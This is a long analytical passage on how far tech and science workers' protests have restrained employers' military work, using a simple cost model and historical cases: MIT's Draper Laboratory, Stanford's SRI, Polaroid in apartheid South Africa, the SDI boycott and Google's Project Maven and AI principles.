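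According to a 2020 analysis, four conditions favored employees. Highly skilled staff were hard to replace because demand for them exceeded supply, and some specialists with little experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Online services need constant maintenance, so management can't wait out a dispute by selling stored goods. Consumers can switch to a competitor if a protest embarrasses the company. Some AI workers had also shown they would leave. In a small UK survey, 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers.

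The fifth factor was the legal and organizational structure of bargaining, which favored employers. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and confidentiality agreements kept many from speaking publicly even after they left.

Belfield expected most of these conditions to continue, but he left open whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand and whether the community would hold together. Governments were funding more doctorates, and newcomers who had not spent years at the same small academic conferences might be less united. Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000, so it was hard to tell how scarce they were. He also suggested treating employees, management and the government as three parties that all had to agree before US technology companies would work widely on military AI. Google signed a classified contract in April 2026 despite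 its employees' petition, which suggests that by then its employees could not veto such work.

An employee's leverage also depends on their personal circumstances. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns with their work and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses came up most often, in 17 responses, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance. Although respondents had 17 years of coding experience on average, many felt unable to do much about their concerns. Some needed the salary, and others would have lost their right to stay in the country if they lost the job.

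What happened to a concern depended heavily on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer pointed out a bug in software that simulated construction cranes, and the company investigated enthusiastically and found a data-entry error. Another, at a payday lender, thought the business model itself was wrong but saw no point in saying so, because that would have meant asking the founders to close the company. Objections to military work are often of this second kind. Because the engineers volunteered for the study, it can't show how common any of these experiences are.

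A broader survey suggests that open refusal is rare. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company, yet 74 percent said they would build a feature that restricts "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security tool that surveils citizens. The question was hypothetical and they might act differently in practice, but a company facing a petition can reasonably assume that most employees who didn't sign will keep working.

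Employees who act together need a basis for claiming a say. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) collected more than 300 collective actions in the technology industry from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 25 involved AI, and ten of the 25 opposed particular contracts. They distinguish three claims. Some workers say that the system harms them, as delivery drivers do when an app sends them the wrong way down a one-way street. Others say that they made the product and should have a say in its use, as engineers at Google and Microsoft usually argued. Still others say that they know the system better than anyone else and can see dangers that management can't or won't see.

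Employees who make the product can stop making it, which makes them harder to ignore, while those who know the system can tell when the company isn't keeping its word.

### A model of the company's choice

A small model shows how these kinds of power combine. It is an invented illustration, and its numbers measure nothing. A company faces a demand from its staff and picks the cheapest of three responses:

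- Refuse openly. This costs D, the damage that employees can do through resignations, lost work and bad publicity. D measures their leverage.
- Make a symbolic promise. This costs S, the trouble of drafting and announcing it, plus p × L, where p is the chance that someone exposes the promise as empty and L is the loss if that happens.
- Accept a real restriction. This costs C, mainly the business that the company gives up.

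Suppose that C is 100, S is 5 and L is 200.

| Cost of refusing (D) | Chance of exposure (p) | Cost of a symbolic promise | Cost of a real restriction | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 45 | 100 | Symbolic promise |
| 60 | 0.6 | 125 | 100 | Open refusal |
| 120 | 0.2 | 45 | 100 | Symbolic promise |
| 120 | 0.6 | 125 | 100 | Real restriction |

If exposure is unlikely, doubling the employees' leverage doesn't change the outcome. With p at 0.2, the company publishes the same empty promise whether D is 60 or 120. Raising p alone doesn't produce a restriction either. If D is 60, raising p to 0.6 makes the empty promise too risky, and the company refuses the employees' demand. Some employees may prefer a refusal to a false promise, because they at least know the company's position. The company restricts itself only when D exceeds C and p is above 0.475.

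Employees can also narrow their demand. If this lowers C to 50, the company accepts the demand when p is 0.6, even with D at 60. When p is 0.2, it still slightly prefers the symbolic promise, which costs it 45, compared with 50 for meeting the demand.

The model's biggest omission is that it treats a restriction as permanent, when companies can withdraw restrictions later. Suppose the cost of 100 is really 10 a year for ten years, and that after two years the company can drop the restriction at a one-time cost of W, from bad press and angry staff. If W is 10, restricting itself for two years and then stopping costs the company only 30, which is less than refusing or promising for show, and much less than keeping the restriction. The company keeps the restriction to the end only if W is more than 80, the cost of the remaining eight years. Much of W comes from what employees could do at the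 time of withdrawal, so the company may withdraw a concession once its employees are no longer scarce or organized.

The quantities in the model also affect one another. An empty promise that placates some of the staff lowers D for the next campaign. Resignations raise D but can lower p, and confidentiality agreements also lower p. C depends on rivals, because a company gives up more by refusing a contract if a competitor will quickly take it.

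A company's response also depends on many people, who may disagree. At Hoechst, the head of pharmaceuticals and the head of chemicals would have estimated C very differently. Some executives want the restriction anyway, and for them C may be close to zero. At Bayshore, the directors chose the real restriction, but the people below them made it symbolic.

### Who deserves the credit?

In the model, the pressure comes from employees. In practice, employees rarely pressure a company alone, so it is hard to know whether the company gave in to them.

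Pressure on companies works best when several groups combine, according to a summary of a paper on corporate governance in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. One example is Google's Project Maven. In 2018 Google employees leaked information about the project to the press, and thousands of employees signed an open letter after the press reported it. Management then faced press coverage and staff protest that reinforced each other. In another example, nonprofit research on police use of facial recognition encouraged employees and investors to act, and the 2020 protests against police brutality added to the pressure, until several competing companies changed their practices. Because these companies changed around the same time, a shared cause probably mattered more than the staff at any one of them.

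That year, Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan report that Microsoft ignored the request but soon after restricted its facial recognition software. The employees may have contributed to a concession they hadn't asked for, or the company may have been following its competitors.

Statistics on many companies can't by themselves show that employee groups change policy. If employees organize mostly where the chief executive seems sympathetic, as Briscoe and colleagues found, then companies with employee groups would have better policies even if the groups achieved nothing. The *Appendix to “LGBT Rights Activism”*, which accompanies a study of the 500 largest corporations, tests whether employee groups arise independently of the companies' other characteristics and adjusts for selection bias. Chuang, Church and Hu, in *Effects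 of Movements and Opportunities*, found that movements inside and outside corporations both mattered to the adoption of same-sex partner benefits, in complicated ways. Companies usually face both kinds of movement at once.

The choice of cases also introduces bias. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found their events mainly by searching English-language news, and 58 percent took place at seven American companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Their catalog records who acted and on what grounds but not whether the company gave in, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Kellogg makes a related criticism of research on social movements, which credited private meeting places for successful campaigns without checking whether failed campaigns had them too. News searches also miss successes in which a manager never proposes a project because they expect employees to revolt.

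Executives' explanations don't reliably show whether employee pressure changed a decision. One senior German drug executive told Weber and colleagues that the industry was "normally not affected in our decisions by public sentiments and demands", although several companies like his were moving their biotechnology abroad at the time. Executives may also do the opposite and credit employees with a decision the company had already made for commercial reasons.

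Better evidence comes from comparing organizations under the same outside pressure, as Weber and colleagues did with six companies and Kellogg with two hospitals. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so such comparisons will always be small. The content of a concession can also help show whether employees caused it. Newspapers, customers and employees all objected to military contracts, so when a company ends one, any of them may have been the cause. Hardly anyone except the staff asks for the right to decline an assignment, so a company that grants it is probably responding to them.

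## What did protests by scientists and engineers change between 1969 and 1987?

Between 1969 and 1987, scientists, engineers and technical workers in the United States protested against missile work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), secret military research at Stanford University, Polaroid's business with the South African government, and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles. MIT and Stanford kept the promises that came out of these protests, but much of the disputed work continued under other owners.

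Students and professors led the campaigns at the two universities, and many of the staff whose work they wanted to stop opposed the campaigns. Polaroid's protesters were ordinary company employees. The physicists who boycotted SDI could turn down its money because professors largely choose which grants to apply for.

### MIT gives up its missile laboratory

Charles Stark Draper built MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory around inertial guidance, a way of steering a missile or spacecraft by sensing its movements, without outside signals. The laboratory designed the guidance systems for the Apollo moon missions and the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. In 1969 protesters focused on one of those missiles, Poseidon, because it could carry several warheads, which they thought would speed up the arms race.

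A mostly student group, the Science Action Coordinating Committee, urged people at MIT to drop weapons research and called a one-day research strike for March 4, 1969. Faculty support fell once newspapers began reporting on it. Professors formed their own group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, and persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection on science and society. The reviewer in Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power* thinks this greatly weakened the strike, and that MIT seriously considered moving the laboratory off campus only when students tried to storm it later that spring.

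Protest seems to have made the difference. According to *In the Public Interest*, a faculty report on research secrecy (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), MIT discussed loosening or cutting its ties with the Instrumentation Laboratory and with Lincoln Laboratory, its air defense research center, in 1956 and 1963 but changed nothing. After March 4, the university took a little over fourteen months to decide.

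In April, MIT's president, Howard Johnson, rejected the students' demand for a moratorium on weapons research and appointed a review panel of students, professors and laboratory staff, chaired by William Pounds, dean of the management school. *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's own history, reports that Draper called it an "inquisition" (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998). The panel recommended more civilian work, fewer secrecy barriers and a standing committee to advise the president on reducing weapons research. Its members agreed that Poseidon no longer belonged in a university laboratory because it had moved beyond basic research, but they disagreed about vertical-takeoff aircraft. The majority thought the aircraft could speed up travel between cities, while the linguist Noam Chomsky expected governments to use them against insurgents (*Universities*, Time).

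That fall the executive committee of MIT's governing board adopted a narrower rule than the students wanted. MIT would take on no new obligations to design systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons", but it would keep advancing technology with defense uses. Draper challenged the policy and lost his post as director. Officially he retired, but he told the New York Times, "I was fired."

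Johnson also told the faculty that MIT would not renew the laboratory's contract for guidance on Poseidon and its predecessor, Polaris, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* (1969). The concession was limited because the two main Poseidon contracts ran until September 1970 and December 1973, as The Tech (1969), MIT's student newspaper, had just reported. MIT was promising to finish its work on one missile without starting on another, so the promise's effect depended on whether the laboratory would work on the next one.

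Radical groups suspected that the talk of converting the laboratory to civilian work was for show, and they obtained a private memo to Johnson from Charles Miller, the laboratory's new director. Johnson was about to announce a $1 million Ford Foundation grant for conversion, and Miller warned him against giving a "misleading illusion" of conversion while MIT's main center for civilian research was $500,000 short. The radicals said the memo had come anonymously by mail, but one of their leaders later admitted that it had been taken from Johnson's office (Sternhell, 1969, *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC*). Miller said they had misread him. Still, the grant came to less than $500 for each of the more than 2,000 people the laboratory had employed at the peak of the Apollo program.

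Johnson made 1969–70 a trial year, in which a standing committee under the chemist John Sheehan, informally called the "Morals Committee", reviewed every research proposal from the two laboratories. Its main test soon came with a proposal to design guidance for the Navy's next missile, Trident I, which the committee held up because of doubts that the work met the new rule. In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln Laboratory could operate under the rule but that the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper, could not, and that MIT would give it up.

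The laboratory's missile work never stopped. In 1971, while it was still a division of MIT, the Navy assigned it to design Trident I's guidance. It became an independent nonprofit corporation on July 1, 1973, after its managers had transferred all its government contracts from MIT. Trident I entered service in 1979. The laboratory went on to design guidance for the Air Force's MX, which could carry up to ten warheads, and for Trident II. In 2023 it won a Navy contract worth up to $2.2 billion to maintain the Trident II system and help develop its successor (Edwards, 2023, *Draper Lands $2.2B Navy Contract for Trident II Missile Guidance Tech Maintenance*). Every submarine-launched ballistic missile the US Navy has deployed has used guidance designed at the laboratory, according to Draper's *Navy Strategic Systems*.

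MIT's rule does fairly well on the five tests. It named a category of work, a committee read each proposal, and the university accepted severe financial consequences to comply. Some MIT officials tried to reverse the decision and failed, and reversing it became nearly impossible once the laboratory had its own board and building. MIT's conduct changed, but the same designers kept working for the Navy.

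The laboratory also kept close ties to MIT after the separation. In 1980 a third of its directors had ties to MIT, and more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there the year before. Wiltshire found in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that MIT's catalogue described the laboratory's work as guidance for "aerospace and marine vehicles", while the laboratory's annual report listed Trident I and cruise missiles.

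### Stanford bans secrecy and sells its institute

Stanford's dispute began over secrecy in 1966, when the university admitted that its electronics laboratories had been running a surveillance study for the CIA for eight years (Leslie 1993, *The Cold War and American Science*). A faculty committee spent the next year surveying classified projects and largely endorsed the existing arrangement. Frederick Terman, who defended the contracts, pointed out that Harvard had publicly banned classified research but let its professors do it as consultants or through joint programs with MIT, which he said some would call "hypocrisy" and others "expediency."

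The protesters' bigger target was the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit that the university had founded in 1946 to do contract research. In 1969 SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts, compared with $16.4 million at the university. Its projects had included research on chemical weapons and on counterinsurgency surveillance in Thailand.

On April 9, 1969, protesters occupied Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory, the center of classified work on campus, and held it for nine days. They used the laboratory's print shop to publish exposés of its research. About 8,000 people then attended an outdoor meeting and voted overwhelmingly to commend the movement for drawing attention to the research. Joseph Pettit, the engineering dean, tried to head off harsher rules by announcing that his school would accept no more classified contracts. But on April 24 the academic senate still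 passed guidelines that in effect ended classified research on campus.

This rule was easier to apply than MIT's because it is clearer whether a contract is classified than whether a system is meant for operational deployment. Professors had also adopted the rule themselves, so an administrator couldn't quietly drop it. Stanford was still defending open research in 1984, when the Pentagon proposed contract terms that would have let its reviewers restrict publication of some findings. The presidents of Stanford, MIT and Caltech told the White House that their universities would refuse sensitive research on those terms, even if it was unclassified.

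Stanford's electronics laboratories held about $2 million in classified contracts that no longer qualified under the university's rule. By that fall 25 staff members had moved to SRI, taking $800,000 in contracts with them, and six others had gone into business for themselves. If all the transferred contracts came from the $2 million, about two-fifths of the banned work moved to SRI. Some of the rest probably ended, which would make Stanford's rule more effective at stopping research than MIT's was.

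The rule did not restrict unclassified military research. In a course that began that fall, graduate students collected details of roughly 100 Pentagon contracts at Stanford and asked the professors in charge to describe them. The professors talked about fundamental questions in science, while Pentagon officials described narrower military uses for the same projects.

A committee of professors and students considered three options for SRI. The majority wanted to sell SRI to itself with covenants, or conditions of sale, that would forbid research on chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" subjects. Some members preferred to sell it for the best price and spend the money on good causes. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control and turn SRI to socially useful research. In a poll, the staff showed little sympathy for any limits on contracts and considerable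 support for leaving the university.

On May 13 the trustees decided to separate SRI from the university without conditions. They said they hoped an independent SRI would take on more social research, but that statement fails all five tests. Under the terms published in January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1 percent of its gross operating revenue, up to a total of $25 million. Its revenue was $58 million in 1969, so at that rate the payments would have continued for about 43 years. During that time, Stanford would receive income from SRI's contracts without having to defend them.

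### Polaroid's ban and the copied delivery note

In 1970 Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, two Black employees of Polaroid, learned that South Africa was using the company's products to make photographs for passbooks. The apartheid government required Black South Africans to carry passbooks at all times and used the documents to control where they lived and moved. Hunter and Williams formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, which demanded that Polaroid stop all sales to South Africa, publicly state its position on apartheid and give its profits from the country to African liberation movements.

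Management replied in a memo that there was no indication the government was using Polaroid's ID-2 identification system to carry out apartheid, according to Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid*. In the same memo, management acknowledged that Polaroid sold the system through an independent distributor, Frank and Hirsch. By Polaroid's own figures, its equipment took 20 percent of all passbook photographs in 1970 (The Harvard Crimson, *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid*).

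In October 1970, two weeks after more than 200 people rallied outside its offices, Polaroid announced it would stop sales that might serve apartheid. It then sent four men to South Africa to investigate, and afterward announced an "experiment" in full-page newspaper advertisements. The company would stay in the country but ban all sales to the government, including the military and police. It also promised better pay and more job training at its distributors. Polaroid fired Hunter in 1971, after she called for a boycott at the United Nations. African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* says it fired Williams too, though the company said he had resigned.

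The ban was clear about what it ruled out, but Polaroid relied on its distributor, Frank and Hirsch, to carry it out, and the distributor earned money by breaking it. The workers saw this at once. Science for the People's *Polaroid Fires Workers* dismissed the company's promise not to sell the identification system to the government as "just a ruse", because Polaroid was still supplying the distributor. Polaroid could enforce the ban by cutting off Frank and Hirsch, but only if it knew about a breach, and it had pushed out the two employees most likely to look for one.

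In 1975 Indrus Naidoo, an employee of the distributor, Frank and Hirsch, found the proof and arranged for someone to send a photocopy of a delivery note to the United States. The note listed two kinds of Polaroid film for delivery on September 22 to the Bantu Reference Bureau in Pretoria, which ran the passbook system. It was unsigned because Naidoo's side had copied it before the film went out. The American Committee on Africa, an activist group, received the information first. Robert Lenzner of the Boston Globe published the story in November 1977, as the magazine Southern Africa recounted soon afterward. It isn't clear why publication took two years.

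Polaroid sent investigators, who confirmed the sales and found out how the distributor, Frank and Hirsch, had hidden them. Frank and Hirsch billed the government through a Johannesburg drugstore and delivered the film directly to government agencies in unmarked cartons and vehicles. An auditor who checked only the invoices would have seen sales to a drugstore. The delivery note exposed the scheme because it listed the film's destination.

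Polaroid's managers denied knowing about the arrangement. On November 21, 1977, the company cut its business ties with South Africa, the first major American firm to do so for political reasons, according to UW Oshkosh's *Polaroid presence in South Africa*. Polaroid gave up little revenue by leaving, since its sales there were less than $5 million a year. The timing also hurt the company, because the activist Steve Biko had recently died in police custody and the government had just banned the group through which Polaroid had been funding African education. Polaroid did not tell its distributors in other countries to stop selling to South Africa.

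Polaroid's experiment may have done more harm than good in the six years before it collapsed. The State Department issued a pamphlet recommending the company's approach to the more than 350 American companies in South Africa, which gave them a respectable reason to stay. The historian Eric Morgan takes a more favorable view in *The World Is Watching* (2006). He argues that the experiment led other companies to question their presence in South Africa and inspired both student divestment campaigns and the Sullivan Principles, a 1977 code for the fair treatment of South African workers. He also argues that the failure of such engagement then set off a larger movement for complete withdrawal.

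Polaroid's case also supports the view that critics can use a company's empty promise against it. Film sales to the passbook office began before 1971, but after the ban each one was a breach that a single document could prove. *Southern Africa* magazine attributed the company's quick exit to its wish to avoid a repeat of the 1970 protests.

### The physicists who refused missile defense money

In the spring of 1985, the SDI program began recruiting university researchers and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with petitions, which they later merged. The signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and pledged neither to seek nor to accept its money. They also argued that scientists who took part would lend the program their universities' prestige just when its backers were seeking more support in Congress.

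By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the petition against SDI, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today. That October, the Christian Science Monitor reported the organizers' count of nearly 7,000 signers, including almost 60 percent of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments. (An online copy of UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985) quotes the Monitor's report.) About 90 scientists signed a rival petition in favor of SDI.

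Unlike the other promises, the pledge did not come from an employer. It bound only the signers, and only their consciences and colleagues could hold them to it. The organizers had retreated from a stronger demand. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice president for research, said that some opponents there had first wanted to ban SDI research from the campus. He believed they dropped the idea because a ban on political and moral grounds would be unworkable and set a dangerous precedent.

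Ballantyne didn't think the boycott threatened anyone who wanted to do SDI research. He was probably right, since a program that needs a few hundred willing researchers can find them even if 60 percent of the best physicists refuse. Many signers probably gave up nothing, because their field had little to do with lasers or missile tracking. Most of the work also didn't depend on physics departments. At MIT, a committee formed in 1986 found that SDI paid for a minor fraction of the research on campus but a major fraction of the program at Lincoln Laboratory, according to MIT News.

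Supporters of the boycott measured success differently. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics at Princeton, wanted the public to see that scientists did not think the system would work (quoted in Papers Past's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*). The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out that a researcher who only wanted to avoid the money could have done so silently. By this measure, the high share of signers at leading departments mattered a good deal, because Congress couldn't easily dismiss them as a fringe. Lisbeth Gronlund, who co-wrote the Cornell petition, had noticed no eagerness among physicists there to defend SDI.

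Congress gave SDI less money than Reagan asked for, but it's hard to say how much the boycott contributed, because budget worries alone might have produced cuts. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories, including Bell Labs, also wrote their own open letter to Congress in June 1986. In 1987 the American Physical Society published a technical study that cast doubt on several of the program's basic assumptions. Gwynne's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* describes how readily people interpreted the study politically.

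Some critics of SDI also opposed the boycott. Jack Ruina, the MIT official in charge of the special laboratories in 1969, had deep concerns about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about restraining university research or pressuring colleagues. His objection is weaker against a personal pledge than against a campus ban, though a graduate student whose professors had all signed might have felt some pressure.

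### Ending the work or moving it

| Promise | What it ruled out | Who could enforce it | Who could check it | Cost of withdrawing it | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's directive, 1969 | New work on weapons meant for deployment | MIT's governing board | A committee that read proposals | Very high after the separation | Continued at the independent Draper Laboratory |
| Stanford's rule, 1969 | Classified research on campus | The faculty | Anyone who could see the contracts | A public reversal by the faculty | Part of it moved to SRI |
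| Polaroid's ban, 1971 | Sales to South Africa's government | Polaroid, by dropping its distributor | In practice, the distributor's staff | Renewed protest | Continued in secret until Polaroid left in 1977 |
| The SDI pledge, 1985–86 | Signers' own use of SDI money | Each signer | Colleagues | Embarrassment | Other researchers did it |

MIT's result on the fifth test depends on whose conduct one examines. The university stopped designing missile guidance, but the same people kept designing it for the United States. To someone who wanted to stop the missiles, this resembles means-ends decoupling. But some moderate students and professors accepted weapons research in general and only thought it had no place in a university, so separation gave them what they wanted. The radicals had said in advance that separation would not satisfy them, and many student activists had opposed it because they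 wanted MIT to keep the laboratories and change the work.

Relocation was easy because the Navy still wanted the missiles, the contracts were transferable, and the engineers were willing to keep working together. The Navy had relied on the laboratory for guidance since 1957 and would have needed time to replace it if it had closed and its staff had dispersed. The protesters could not bring that about because the engineers did not want to stop. The same petition from the guidance designers would have had much more leverage.

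Relocation also removed the means of objecting. While MIT owned the laboratory, a faculty committee could hold up the Trident proposal, but after 1973 no such committee existed. A local group picketed the laboratory every Monday in 1980, and in 1983 Cambridge voters rejected, by 60 percent to 40, a ballot initiative to make the city nuclear-free. The laboratory's own historians list easier decision-making without MIT's hierarchy among the benefits of independence.

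The covenants proposed for SRI were the only proposal in these disputes that would have still applied to the work under a new owner. Stanford would have had to police contracts that were often secret. It would also have had a financial reason not to look closely, since its income from the sale would have risen with SRI's revenue, but a covenant would still have given someone the right to object.

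Moving the research off campus probably helped the campus rules last. At Stanford, some of the people with the strongest reason to fight the ban took their contracts and left. At MIT, professors who wanted to do classified research could go to Lincoln Laboratory. MIT's policy allowed the provost to approve classified projects on campus, but Chan and colleagues found in 2002 that no provost had approved one since 1975. They recommended that MIT keep classified research off campus and strengthen its relationship with Draper Laboratory, so professors would have somewhere to do it.

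## How long did Google's 2018 limits on military AI last?

Google's ban on AI for weapons lasted six years and eight months, from June 2018 to February 2025, and the company had returned to large defense contracts well before it deleted the ban. By comparison, Stanford was still defending its ban on classified research fifteen years after the faculty adopted it. Google adopted its ban in response to the protest over Project Maven, but it had made a broader promise about military AI four years before that.

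### What Google promised DeepMind

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, for $600 million, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted a say in how Google used their work. Hassabis said the acquisition agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes", Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

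This restriction was broader than any that Google's staff won later, since it covered every military use, including harmless ones such as scheduling. But the two companies never published the agreement, and probably nobody else could have enforced it. After the sale, DeepMind's managers worked for Google, the company it restricted.

The founders had also negotiated an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full range of human mental abilities). Hodson's source described the board as having solid legal backing. The agreement covered AGI, which did not yet exist, and left DeepMind's ordinary products to Google. TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts* reported in 2024 that an independent ethics board, which DeepMind's leaders had hoped would govern uses of its technology,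 met only once. Google's company-wide AI principles soon replaced it.

DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the lab with its other AI team. By 2024 Google was selling DeepMind's technology to militaries as part of its cloud software. A DeepMind employee told TIME that such contracts were no longer "really our decision".

In July 2018 DeepMind signed, as an organization, a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Signers promised to take no part in developing, making, trading or using these weapons, and not to "support" such work. More than 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed when the institute announced the pledge in Conn's *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018).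 The Next Web (2018) named all three DeepMind founders among the signers, and Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, also signed.

The pledge used the broad word "support", but the institute defined the weapons narrowly, as systems that identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This definition excluded the drones of the time, which people controlled, so someone could have signed the pledge and kept working on Project Maven. Like the physicists' pledge against missile defense money, this pledge depended on the signers' consciences and reputations.

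### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 because its 1,100 drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software to find and label buildings and other objects in the footage so analysts could pick out targets faster in the bombing campaign against the Islamic State. Google won its share of the work that September, after what one of its sales staff called a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". Google's engineers worked mainly on detecting and classifying objects, and did some tracking. In October a team visited an Air Force base in California to meet the analysts who would start testing the system the following June.

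Few people at Google knew about this. The company was a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia firm, and under the terms neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes emails from September 2017 in which executives discussed whether to announce the deal. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist of Google's cloud division, worried about what would happen if the press picked up the idea that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Aileen Black, of the defense sales team, predicted that the news would get out anyway and suggested releasing it "on our terms", but Google did not announce the deal.

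The same emails show why the contract mattered to the cloud division. Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, but Black expected the program's budget to reach $250 million a year. She also linked it to a much larger Pentagon cloud contract, and was pleased that the Pentagon was speeding up the security certification Google needed for such work.

Word spread inside the company, and in March 2018 Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the Maven contract. Diane Greene, the head of the cloud division, told staff that it was worth "only" $9 million and was for non-offensive purposes. Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) reported that some of Google's AI engineers dismissed that description. The employees' open letter had about 3,000 signatures in April and more than 4,000 by June. Live Science's *Google Will End Its 'Evil' Partnership with the US Military*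 reported that its signers wanted Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter.

About a dozen employees resigned, by most accounts. On June 1 Greene told her division that Google would not renew the contract. She said the company would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for it, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). A company's reasons for giving way are rarely this easy to establish. Executives had written privately that they wanted the work and expected it to grow, and the executive in charge then blamed the protest for its end.

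It was unclear from the start how much Google had promised on June 1. The protesters' celebratory email quoted Greene as saying that Google "will not pursue similar DoD [Department of Defense] contracts," but nobody had defined "similar." Several people with knowledge of the decision also told The Intercept (2018) that the company had not committed to turning down other military AI contracts.

Google kept working on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019. That month The Intercept (2019) published an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, said an unnamed technology company would take over. The new contractor would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers, but without Google's AI services. Walker said Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. The arrangement kept Google's promise not to renew, but, as at MIT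 and Stanford, the work went on elsewhere, and in this case Google may have continued to earn money from it. Walker did not explain in the email how Google would be paid.

### The principles and the five tests

On June 7, 2018, six days after Greene's announcement, Google published seven objectives for its AI work and listed four kinds of application that it would not "design or deploy": technology likely to cause overall harm; weapons and anything else mainly meant or used to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people"; surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"; and technology whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google said it would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. One reaction that day was Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit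 Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

The list could be read as either allowing or prohibiting Maven itself. Software that labels buildings in a video does not injure anyone, and an officer decides whether to strike. Google maintained that the project was intended to save lives, and on that view the list allowed it. But if finding targets faster "directly facilitates" injury, the list prohibited it. Google never had to decide publicly, because it dropped Maven under a separate promise.

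The ban left a wider gap for general-purpose services. It covered weapons whose principal purpose was to cause injury, which is not the principal purpose of a cloud platform or a language model, even if a customer uses it that way. Google admitted on the day it published the principles that it could not control every downstream use of its technology.

The items on weapons and surveillance in Google's 2018 principles had no exception, so the weapons ban was stricter than critics sometimes acknowledge. TIME pointed out that the principles let Google develop harmful technology if it concluded that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, but that exception applied only to the first item on the list, general harm.

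The petitioners got about two-thirds of what they had asked for. Google drafted and publicized a policy, but its executives kept the power to enforce it. The protesters had anticipated this in their June 1 email, which warned, "We must ensure that we are not cut out of the process," referring to the governance of the principles as much as the wording. Google then set up several internal programs to review projects, including a Responsible Innovation team. The reviewers answered to the same management that wanted the contracts, and employees outside the review had no formal way to challenge a decision.

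It was also hard to check whether the limits were being followed. According to Google's *Responsible AI*, the company has published a report on its AI work every year since 2019, but a company's own report is unlikely to dwell on a contract its staff would object to. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of what government customers did on its cloud. Google might therefore have found it difficult or impossible to learn that a customer had broken its rules.

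The only deterrent to withdrawing the principles was the anger it would provoke. Google would have faced a lot of anger in June 2018, when thousands of employees were organized and the press was watching. But the principles included no notice period or procedure for changing them, and Google had stated in them that it was willing to adapt its approach over time.

### What Google turned down and what it took

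The best-known refusal came in October 2018, when Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's ten-year, $10 billion cloud contract. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract. The second reason makes the withdrawal weaker evidence that the principles constrained Google. Google may also have given up little by withdrawing, since Bloomberg News had reported in June that it was a long shot for JEDI even before the protests, because rivals knew far more about the old systems that large agencies use.

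The protests had also damaged Google's chances with the customer. That April, a senior defense official called the company's internal ambivalence "baggage." Employees can thus restrain a company even if its managers ignore the written rule, because a buyer may go elsewhere for as long as it fears another revolt.

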